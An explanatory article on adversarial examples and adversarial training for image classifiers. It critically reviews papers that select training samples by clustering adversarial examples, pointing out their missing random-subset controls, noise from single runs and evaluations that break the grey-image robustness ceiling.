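# Selecting samples for adversarial training by clustering adversarial examples

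## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and clustering

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on such inputs with their correct labels. This gives partial protection but multiplies the computation needed for training, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same protection from fewer examples. One proposal is to group the altered inputs into clusters and train on a selection from those clusters. Any such scheme should be judged by whether its selection works better than an equal number of examples picked at random.

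### Making an adversarial example

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the version that surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint, the pattern changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". No value moved by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and the two images look the same to a person.

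The perturbation, δ, is the pattern added to the original input to make the adversarial example. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel's value may change. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255, because brightness in an 8-bit image runs from 0 to 255. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range.

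Why would such a small change matter? Goodfellow and colleagues put it down to high dimensions. Take a linear model that scores an image x by the product w·x, where w holds one weight per pixel. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If every entry of δ is ε times the sign of the matching weight, all n pixels push the score the same way, and the total change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A larger image leaves ε where it was, but the change in the score grows with n. Neural networks are not linear, but the three researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The trick is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

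$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial example, y the correct label and θ the network's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. FGSM therefore changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which takes a single backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works.

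Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and 𝒮 is the set of all perturbations within the budget. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 the paper's training attack used seven steps of 2/255 each with a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, seven steps could move a pixel by 14/255, which exceeds the budget. Each run starts from a random point near the original image. For a handful of test images the team restarted PGD 100,000 times and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that no other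 gradient-based attack would do much better.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

𝒟 is the distribution that the labelled images come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the trainer then looks for parameters that make even that loss low, which is the outer minimum. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network is then trained on the attacked image with an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut for smooth functions, since the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Common networks do not meet the theorem's conditions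 exactly, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

The solution to the inner problem depends on θ, which changes with every update. An adversarial example from the tenth epoch (pass through the training data) may no longer fool the network in the fiftieth, so the attack has to run repeatedly. Any grouping of adversarial examples becomes outdated for the same reason.

FGSM takes less computation than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with it, giving equal weight to the clean and attacked versions of each image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86.2% or above, so the improvement depended on the direction of the perturbation. But they tested against FGSM, the same attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that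 at larger budgets, FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that at a budget of 12/255, an FGSM-trained network classified 80.23% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% of strongly attacked ones.

That leaves multi-step attacks, which are slow. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, estimate that adversarial training takes five to ten times as much computation as standard training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of an image through the network. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per image. With a 10-step attack it takes about 27, or nine times as many: twenty for the attack steps,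 one for a clean output that the attack needs, and six for the loss and the update.

Their count is for TRADES, the common variant of adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training on attacked images alone tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The TRADES loss therefore combines the usual classification loss on the clean image with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and its attacked version. The weight on this penalty controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Robust models still lose some clean accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, found no robust CIFAR-10 model in that setting with higher clean accuracy than an ordinary model of the same architecture, and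 the gaps for direct matches ranged from 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. When the budget instead limited the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, some robust CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the ordinary reference model.

### Reading a robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The number is meaningful only when reported with the attack and its perturbation budget, as three CIFAR-10 models show.

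| Model | Attack | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained network, Mądry and colleagues | FGSM | 8/255 | 56.1% |
| same | PGD, 7 steps | 8/255 | 50.0% |
| same | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 45.8% |
| TRADES network, Li and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps | 4/255 | 69.17% |
| same | PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 51.83% |
| same | PGD, 50 steps | 16/255 | 19.43% |
| same | AutoAttack | not given | 49.06% |
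| One-step-trained network, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 51.31% |
| same | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 42.43% |

The first network loses ten points between the weakest attack and the strongest, with the budget unchanged. The second could pass for a 69% model or a 19% model, depending on the budget. (The missing budget for its AutoAttack figure is presumably 8/255, the usual one.)

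AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, including modified versions of PGD, and an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of them. It has no settings for the evaluator to tune, so nobody can make a defence look stronger by tuning the attack badly. One of the attacks does not use gradients, which is important because some defences make gradients useless to the attacker but leave the network as easy to fool as before.

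AutoAttack gives lower accuracy than PGD, but the gap varies a lot. It is nearly nine points for the last network in the table and under three for the TRADES network, if the budgets match. Bartoldson and colleagues report a gap of about one point for their own PGD test, which uses a different loss. Subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD figure therefore doesn't give a reliable AutoAttack figure, and a small lead under PGD alone is weak evidence of greater robustness.

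*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder test than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first objection matters little when every model in the comparison has had adversarial training. As of June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

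The highest published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 appears to be 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured it themselves in *MeanSparse*, after adding a filtering step to a network already trained by Bartoldson and colleagues. That network had scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The highest achievable accuracy may well be below 100%, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the Bartoldson team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their network had misclassified. Assuming that people would label all the other images correctly, the results put human accuracy near 90%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three raters, all from inside the project.

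A study of sample selection should be compared with the 49.06% in the table, not with the record. That result comes from a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A selection method that uses the same network and a third of the data would need to match it.

### Three clustering algorithms

Clustering divides items into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Three algorithms come up in this field.

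K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Every point ends up in a cluster, even outliers.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest until it reaches the number of clusters the user wants. A naive implementation computes the distance between every pair of points, which is about 1.25 billion distances for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

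DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) groups points in dense regions. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius starts a cluster, which spreads through neighbouring dense points. Points that no cluster reaches are labelled as noise. The number of clusters is determined from the data. The noise label is useful for sample selection because it identifies examples that can be dropped.

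### What to cluster

All three algorithms depend on distances, so the choice of what to measure distances between matters a great deal. There are three candidates, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For instance, the abstract of *Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness* (2023) describes grouping perturbations, but the paper's distance formula subtracts one altered image from another.

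One option is to cluster the altered images, x + δ. The difference between two altered images is (x₁ − x₂) + (δ₁ − δ₂). With a perturbation budget of 8/255, δ₁ − δ₂ is at most 16/255 at any pixel, about 6% of the brightness range, whereas two unrelated photographs can differ at a pixel by the whole range. The clusters should therefore mostly group similar pictures, with the attack having only a minor influence. The perturbation has more influence on MNIST, where a budget of 0.3 of the range is common.

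Clustering the perturbations δ alone leaves the original images out of the comparison. FGSM sets nearly every entry of δ to +ε or −ε, so the distance between two perturbations depends almost entirely on how many entries differ in sign.

The last candidate is the latent features, the numbers that a network computes for an input in its last layer before the class scores. Distances between them reflect how the network represents images, so two photographs with few pixels in common can be close together. The features change as the network trains. *Improving the Efficiency of Self-Supervised Adversarial Training through Latent Clustering-Based Selection* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) applies k-means to the latent features of images before they are attacked.

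### The point of selection decides the saving

Altered images and perturbations exist only after the attack has run, whereas latent features of the original image can be computed beforehand with one forward pass. This difference in timing affects the amount of computation more than the choice of clustering algorithm does.

A "pass" is one run forward and backward through the network. A 10-step attack takes ten passes and the training update takes one, so each image requires 11 passes. Suppose a method keeps 30% of the images.

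- If it selects after the attack, every image still costs ten passes, and only the update gets cheaper: 10 + 0.3 = 10.3 passes per image, a saving of 6%.
- If it selects before the attack, the discarded images cost nothing: 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 passes per image, a saving of 70%.

Selecting samples after the attack saves at most one pass in eleven, or 9%, even if almost all of them are discarded. By the more detailed count of Bartoldson and colleagues, it would save more, about 16%, because a TRADES update takes more compute than a plain one. Selecting before the attack would still save 70%. None of these figures includes the compute used for the selection itself.

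A method can avoid this problem by selecting samples rarely. If it attacks the whole dataset once every 20 epochs and trains on the chosen 30% until the next selection, the extra attack adds only half a pass per image per epoch. The total is then 3.8 passes, a saving of about 65%. Li and colleagues use this schedule, and with 30% of CIFAR-10 one of their methods cut the time per epoch from 416.20 to 120.70 seconds. However, the adversarial examples used to choose the subset become outdated as the network trains.

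Selecting examples after every attack saves hardly any training time, so a method that does this has to be justified by higher robust accuracy. Accuracy could improve if the discarded examples were making the network less robust.

### The random-subset control

Discarding 70% of the data makes training faster no matter which examples are discarded. Showing that a selection method chose well therefore requires a random-subset control, in which the same number of examples is picked at random and the network, attack, budget and number of updates stay the same. A comparison with the full dataset shows how much accuracy is lost by using the smaller set, but only the random-subset control shows whether the clustering, or any other criterion, helped.

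Random subsets are hard to beat because they keep roughly the same mix of classes and of easy and hard images as the full dataset, while a more sophisticated selection criterion can distort that mix unnoticed. Li and colleagues point to an earlier method that pruned adversarial training data by loss and did worse than random sub-sampling on clean accuracy, robustness and training time.

Each kind of run also needs to be repeated. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), three runs of the same PGD training on CIFAR-10, with different random seeds, averaged 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. A half-point lead over a single random subset is within that spread.

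## Training on one random cluster: the first MNIST experiment

*Improving Robustness of Deep Networks Using Cluster-Based Adversarial Training* (Rasheed and Khan, 2023) was the first attempt to train on clusters of adversarial examples. Rasheed and Khan reasoned that some adversarial examples do little for a network's robustness and may reduce its clean accuracy, so training should use only the relevant ones. These are hard to pick out individually, so they used clustering to pick them in groups. They reported that this beat ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, but called the results preliminary. Run-to-run spread matters a great deal in this experiment. With a third colleague, they later developed a more elaborate method in *Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness*, which also groups examples by their effect on the model.

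The paper appeared under the name of the *Russian Law Journal*, an odd place for machine learning research. According to Retraction Watch's *Three journals’ web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*, the journal's web domain expired at the end of 2022, and someone had set up an imitation site by January 2023. It is unclear whether this paper went to the original journal or the imitation, so a specialist may never have reviewed its numbers.

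### The procedure

Rasheed and Khan scaled the pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then attacked the training images with FGSM or up to 20 steps of PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.5, half the brightness range. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and distances become less informative in so many dimensions, so they reduced each attacked image to two numbers. For the main results, they did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the images vary most.

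They then clustered these points with k-means, agglomerative clustering or DBSCAN, chose one cluster at random, and added only its members to the clean training data. The network trained on the adversarial examples for a single epoch. Rasheed and Khan acknowledged that clean and adversarial data should ideally be mixed on the fly, but they had many algorithms and settings to compare.

Taking one whole cluster is a strange way to get a useful sample, because its members resemble one another and may include attacked versions of only a few of the ten digits. A random subset of the same size would contain all ten. The experiment had no random-subset control, so it can't show which would have worked better. The method also saves little computation because it selects images after attacking them. With 20-step PGD, training on a tenth of the attacked images saves about 4% of the computation spent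 generating adversarial examples and training on them.

Without a defence, the network correctly classified 97.01% of clean test images, 5.05% of those attacked with FGSM and 2.44% of those attacked with PGD. Ordinary adversarial training left clean accuracy at 96.99% and raised accuracy to 30.16% under FGSM and 28.88% under PGD. The table gives robust accuracy (in percent) for each number of clusters, with ordinary adversarial training in the first row.

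| Clusters | k-means, FGSM | Agglomerative, FGSM | k-means, PGD | Agglomerative, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 30.16 | 30.16 | 28.88 | 28.88 |
| 1 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 39.0 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 33.1 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| 8 | 35.6 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
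| 9 | 34.3 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 35.4 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 35.1 |

Under PGD, agglomerative clustering with seven clusters scores more than 15 points higher than ordinary adversarial training (the first row). Under FGSM, both clustering algorithms score more than five points higher than ordinary adversarial training at their best settings.

### One cluster is the whole dataset

The row for one cluster is the most informative in the table. That cluster contains every adversarial example, so choosing a cluster at random selects all of them. Both algorithms should then be identical to ordinary adversarial training, apart from random differences such as the network's starting weights and the order of the images.

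But the results differ widely. Under FGSM, k-means scored 29.9% and agglomerative clustering 33.9%. Under PGD, the order reversed and the gap grew to 7.4 points, with k-means at 39.0% and agglomerative clustering at 31.6%. The ordinary run should have been equivalent to both, but it scored 28.88% under PGD, about ten points below the one-cluster k-means run.

Rasheed and Khan noticed that one cluster seemed to help and offered an explanation: clustering acts as a filter that removes irrelevant samples far from the cluster centre. That can't be right, because with a single cluster neither k-means nor agglomerative clustering leaves any point out, however distant. (The claim that both algorithms beat ordinary adversarial training with one cluster is also slightly wrong: k-means fell just short under FGSM, with 29.9% against 30.16%.)

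A simpler explanation is that the results vary a lot from run to run. After a single epoch on adversarial examples, small random differences may have large effects on the network, though testing this would require repeated runs.

All 20 clustering runs in the table beat the ordinary run under PGD, which is harder to attribute to noise. If the ordinary run came from the same distribution as the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the lowest, or about 5%. It may have been an unlucky run, or the ordinary training may have differed from the clustering runs in some other way. Neither explanation would show that clustering helps, because the one-cluster runs have the same advantage without selecting anything. Under FGSM, only 11 of the 20 runs beat the ordinary one.

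### The best of ten noisy runs

Each pair of one-cluster runs gives a rough estimate of the spread. The sample standard deviation of two results that differ by d is d/√2, which is 4.0/√2 ≈ 2.8 points under FGSM and 7.4/√2 ≈ 5.2 points under PGD.

Trying ten settings and reporting the best one will produce an apparent gain even if the settings make no difference. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to R Documentation's *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*. If the number of clusters had no effect, and every run was an independent draw from the same normal distribution as the one-cluster results, the best of ten runs would still exceed the mean by that much on average.

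| Attack | Mean of one-cluster runs | Standard deviation | Expected best of ten | Best k-means | Best agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.9% | 2.8 points | 36.3% | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| PGD | 35.3% | 5.2 points | 43.4% | 41.2% | 44.4% |

Noise alone would be enough to produce the reported best results. Three of the four are slightly below the expected value, and the fourth is one point above it.

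The method is too imprecise to support such close agreement, because two runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. GraphPad's *The confidence interval of a standard deviation* puts the 95% interval for two values at 0.45 to 31.9 times the estimate. For PGD, that is 2.4 to 167 points, and an accuracy can't vary by 167 points. At the lower end, the expected best under PGD would be only 38.9%, and both algorithms would have beaten it. Luck could therefore explain the gains, but the calculation doesn't rule out a real effect.

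Averages are less sensitive to this problem. Across both algorithms, the 18 FGSM runs with two to ten clusters averaged 29.7%, compared with 31.9% for the two one-cluster runs. Under PGD, the averages were 35.7% and 35.3%. If training on a selected cluster helped in general, the averages for two to ten clusters should be clearly higher, and they aren't. The averages don't rule out that one particular number of clusters works well.

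However, the table gives little reason to think so. Eight clusters was the best setting for k-means under both attacks but the worst for agglomerative clustering under FGSM. Agglomerative clustering did best with four clusters under FGSM and seven under PGD. The paper's text gives four as the best number for k-means, judged by the average of clean and robust accuracy, but in its tables the average is highest at eight, and four gave the worst k-means result under FGSM.

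The same caution applies to the choice of dimension reduction. Rasheed and Khan compared PCA with t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and judged t-SNE better suited to the task. That comparison used k-means under FGSM, where the ten results with PCA range from 22.8% to 35.6%. Repeated runs would be needed to show that t-SNE's lead was larger than the noise.

### The DBSCAN result

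DBSCAN's reported result is too high for the same explanation. It reached 53.1% under FGSM, more than 17 points above the best result from either of the other algorithms. That is over seven standard deviations above the one-cluster mean, or about four using the larger spread from the PGD runs. These estimates are rough, but ordinary run-to-run noise still seems an unlikely cause.

DBSCAN is also the only algorithm for which the filtering explanation could work, since it can discard isolated points as noise. But Rasheed and Khan reported only its best result, and without results for other settings, we can't tell whether 53.1% was typical. The summary also has no PGD figure for DBSCAN. A fair test would compare several DBSCAN runs with random subsets of the same size, under a stronger attack than FGSM.

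Rasheed and Khan also noted that DBSCAN's clean accuracy, 97.3%, was higher than the undefended network's 97.1%, and suggested that clustering could serve as data augmentation. The difference is 20 images out of 10,000. One of the one-cluster k-means runs also reached 97.3% without any selection.

The summary table lists the undefended network's accuracy under FGSM as 0.50, or 50%, but the text gives 5.05%. If the table were right, ordinary adversarial training would have made the network easier to fool, and only DBSCAN would have improved on no defence. The text's figure is more plausible because it fits the 2.44% accuracy under PGD, so the table probably has a misplaced decimal point.

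### The grey-image check

All these comparisons rely on robust accuracies, which can't measure robustness at a budget of 0.5. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this budget lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from the middle value. The attacker can therefore set every pixel to 0.5 without exceeding the budget, which turns a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 into the same grey square.

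Call that square g and the network f. A test image with label y counts as robustly classified only if the network gives the answer y for every image within the budget, and g is always one of them. The network can give only one answer for g, and that answer is correct for only one class:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; P\big(f(g) = y\big) \;\le\; \max_{c}\, P(y = c)$$

The right-hand side is the share of the largest class. git-disl's *MNIST Dataset* lists 1,135 ones among the 10,000 test images, more than any other digit, so the ceiling is 11.35%. The ceiling is above 10% only because the classes differ in size.

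Every clustering result and both figures for ordinary adversarial training exceed this ceiling. The lowest clustering result is 21.6%, and DBSCAN's 53.1% is nearly five times the ceiling. In each case, the attack missed adversarial examples that certainly existed. The ceiling depends on the pixel scale that the paper describes. If the code had used a wider scale, a budget of 0.5 would have been a smaller change and the ceiling would not apply.

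FGSM could easily miss the grey square because it computes its direction only once, at the original image. A black pixel goes to 0.5 if the sign is positive and stays black if it is negative, assuming the code keeps pixels in the valid range. The result is solid grey only if every pixel's sign is right. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, since even weak adversarial training can defeat it by making the gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking).

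PGD should do better, but it needs a step size of at least 0.025 to use the full budget of 0.5 in 20 steps. Masked gradients could still lead it in the wrong direction, even with a large step.

Another of Carlini and colleagues' checks is that attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one. Here the multi-step attack succeeded less often: across the 20 clustering runs per attack, average accuracy was 29.9% under one-step FGSM and 35.6% under multi-step PGD. This is weaker evidence than the grey square, because the clean accuracies differ between the two sets of runs, so the networks were probably separate. Each was probably trained on the attack it later faced, which Carlini and colleagues also advise against.

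Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, used the grey-image check to expose a faulty evaluation of SABRE, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted with a reported accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5. The evaluation code contained a line that replaced SABRE's useful gradients with a poor estimate. When Carlini removed that line, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at a budget of 0.3, and then to 0% when he increased the attack from 7 steps to 100.

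The ceiling also undermines the ranking of the methods. Since at most 11.35% is possible, a network that scores 44% may only be better at making the attack fail than one that scores 29%. Rasheed and Khan could have avoided this with the more common MNIST budget of 0.3. Black pixels can then rise only to 0.3 and white ones can fall only to 0.7, so the attack can't turn the whole image the same grey. According to Carlini, properly implemented adversarial training keeps roughly 90% accuracy on MNIST at that budget, a much harder baseline to beat than 30%.

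## Adversarial structural clustering: grouping examples by distance and damage

Rasheed and Khan's first experiment clustered attacked images by appearance alone. Adversarial structural clustering (ASC), which they developed with Asad Masood Khattak, also considers how each attacked image affects the network. *Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Applied Sciences* in October 2023, reports that ASC beat both ordinary adversarial training and plain clustering on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But plain clustering accounts for most of the gain, and the experiments don't show that either kind of clustering beats picking examples at random.

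They chose clustering because it should group "similar adversarial examples, which lead to similar misclassifications". This is an assumption, since they never checked whether the members of a cluster cause the same errors. They also drew on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the training examples it would learn the most from. ASC treats examples that represent different kinds of adversarial structure as the most informative, and outliers as noise.

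### Three definitions of damage

ASC starts after an attack has produced the adversarial examples. Each example x′ gets a "degradation potential", a measure of the harm it does to the network f:

$$\Delta(x') = \nabla L\big(f(x';\theta),\,y\big)$$

This is defined as the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so it has one entry per input value, or 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). But the researchers also describe it as the change in loss that the example causes, which is a single number. Later they suggest using the network's class probabilities, which would make it a list of ten numbers.

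These quantities would produce different clusters. Suppose that after an attack, the network assigns only 10% probability to the correct class for both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, both images have a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. A measure based on loss treats them as equally damaging, even if the network classifies the 3 as an 8 and the 7 as a 1. But the rationale for clustering concerns which mistake the network makes.

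Class probabilities show which class the network mistakes an image for, but not its correct label. For example, after an attack, the network might read a 3 as an 8 with 90% confidence and still recognize a real 8 with 90% confidence. If the other 10% falls on the same classes, the two examples have the same degradation potential, even though the first is a serious error and the second is correct.

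Getting the gradient, the loss or the class probabilities at the finished adversarial example takes one more run through the network, because FGSM computes its gradient at the original image and PGD computes its last gradient just before the final step. So the three researchers aren't quite right when they say that the attack has already calculated the degradation potential and the code only needs to save it. The extra run takes little computation compared with a 20-step attack.

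### Adding damage to distance

The distance between two adversarial examples combines how different they look with how differently they affect the network:

$$D(x'_1,x'_2)=\lVert x'_1-x'_2\rVert_p+\lambda\,\big|\Delta(x'_1)-\Delta(x'_2)\big|$$

The first term is the distance in pixel space, and the experiments used Euclidean distance (p = 2). The weight λ controls how much the damage term counts, so two images that look alike can still be far apart if one does much more damage.

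In the published algorithm, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence replaces the simple difference in the second term. It measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here i runs over the classes, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. This version works only if the degradation potential is the list of class probabilities. It can't use a gradient, which can have negative entries and doesn't sum to one, or a single loss value, which isn't a distribution.

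KL divergence also depends on the order of the pair. If P gives two classes 90% and 10%, and Q gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37 from P to Q but 0.51 from Q to P. Clustering algorithms normally expect a distance to be the same in both directions. The three researchers noticed the asymmetry and suggested always using the more harmful example as P. This would make the measure symmetric, not give the clustering a direction as they suggested, because the same example is P whatever the order of the pair. The published algorithm doesn't include this rule. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, would have been a simpler choice.

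The damage term may also be too small to matter much. For example, if two MNIST images are attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.5 and the perturbations have opposite signs at half of the 784 pixels, the images are at least 9.9 apart, even if the original digits were identical. If the network assigns one image a 99% probability of being an 8 and the other a 1% probability, the damage term adds only a little over 2 to the distance with λ = 0.5, the value in the experiments. Unless the probabilities are more extreme, pixel distance dominates, and ASC's clusters may be much like plain ones.

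### Clustering from a distance matrix

The algorithm computes the degradation potential of every adversarial example and then the distance between every pair, and passes the resulting matrix to "any clustering algorithm".

K-means can't use such a matrix, because it needs the distance from every point to the mean of each cluster. The matrix holds only distances between examples, and the mean usually isn't one of those examples. K-medoids, a variant that uses an actual example as each centre, would work. The experiments still include an ASC version of k-means, which had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The code must therefore have included a step that the published algorithm doesn't describe.

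The matrix is also very large. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so there are 60,000² = 3.6 billion distances, or about half that if the distance is symmetric. At four bytes each, the full matrix takes up 14.4 GB, more than the 11 GB of memory on the single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card the researchers used. They could have stored the matrix elsewhere or clustered the examples in smaller batches, but they don't mention doing either.

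One of their stated aims was to reduce computation, but they report no running times. ASC could save little computation anyway, because it selects examples after the attack and the clustering itself takes time.

### Choosing examples from the clusters

*Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness* offers two rules for selecting examples, without stating which one produced the results.

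Under the random-cluster rule, each training iteration uses all the adversarial examples from one randomly chosen cluster. Rotating through the clusters is meant to expose the network to a wide variety of perturbations. However, each example belongs to exactly one cluster, so if all n clusters are equally likely to be chosen, every example has a 1/n chance of selection, regardless of the size of its cluster or how typical the example is. A random subset containing one nth of the data would give every example the same chance.

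Over a long training run, the random-cluster rule doesn't favour any example over another, except that with DBSCAN it never selects noise points, because they belong to no cluster. Otherwise, the rule only groups similar examples together during training, which is more likely to hurt than help because training normally relies on well-mixed batches.

The centre-weighted rule draws from all clusters but prefers examples close to the centre of their cluster. For an example x at distance d from the centre of cluster C, the selection probability is

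$$p(x,C)=\frac{1}{d(x,C)+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the perturbation budget. The assumption is that examples near the centre are typical and that distant ones may be noise.

The formula doesn't give a valid probability, because it comes to almost 2 at a distance of 0.5. Dividing each weight by the total would fix this, but would also require choosing how many examples to draw, which the paper doesn't specify. If the code instead used the weights directly as probabilities, the number of examples selected would depend on the units of distance.

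The preference for the centre may also be weak. If the distances in a cluster run from 8 to 12, the closest example is only 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the farthest, which isn't far from drawing uniformly at random. Only k-means computes centres as part of its normal operation. A DBSCAN cluster can be curved, so its mean may lie outside it.

Neither rule uses closeness to the decision boundary, although according to the introduction it guides the clustering because examples near the boundary are easier to attack. The distance formula includes it only indirectly, through the damage term. Preferring typical examples could even mean choosing images far from the boundary.

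### The entropy argument

The three researchers also give a theoretical argument about how the number of clusters affects information content. They use entropy, which measures how uncertain it is which cluster a randomly drawn example belongs to:

$$H=-\sum_{y=1}^{K}p(y)\log p(y)$$

K is the number of clusters and p(y) is the probability of cluster y. The paper suggests that more clusters could reduce the entropy, because each cluster's probability becomes smaller.

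Entropy is highest when all clusters are equally likely, and this maximum, log K, rises with the number of clusters K. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for one cluster, 0.69 for two and 2.30 for ten. Splitting a cluster of probability p in two adds p times the entropy of the split, which is never negative, so a split can't lower the total. Agglomerative clustering with K + 1 clusters is the K-cluster solution with one cluster split, so its entropy never falls as K grows. K-means can rearrange its clusters when K changes, so its entropy may fall.

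The three researchers also conclude that more dimensions can lead to higher entropy, but their assumptions can imply the opposite. They assume that a cluster's probability is proportional to its volume, and that its volume is proportional to W^(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions and W is the sum of squared distances from the cluster's points to its centre. Suppose there are two clusters, and one's W is 10% larger than the other's. In two dimensions, their probabilities are 52% and 48%, so the entropy is close to its maximum. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the larger cluster is about 10¹⁶ times as likely as the smaller one, and the entropy is practically zero.

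The volume calculation is unnecessary, since p(y) is the share of examples in cluster y, which can be counted directly. The errors don't affect the accuracy figures, because neither selection rule uses entropy. But because of them, the argument can't be used to choose the number of clusters.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

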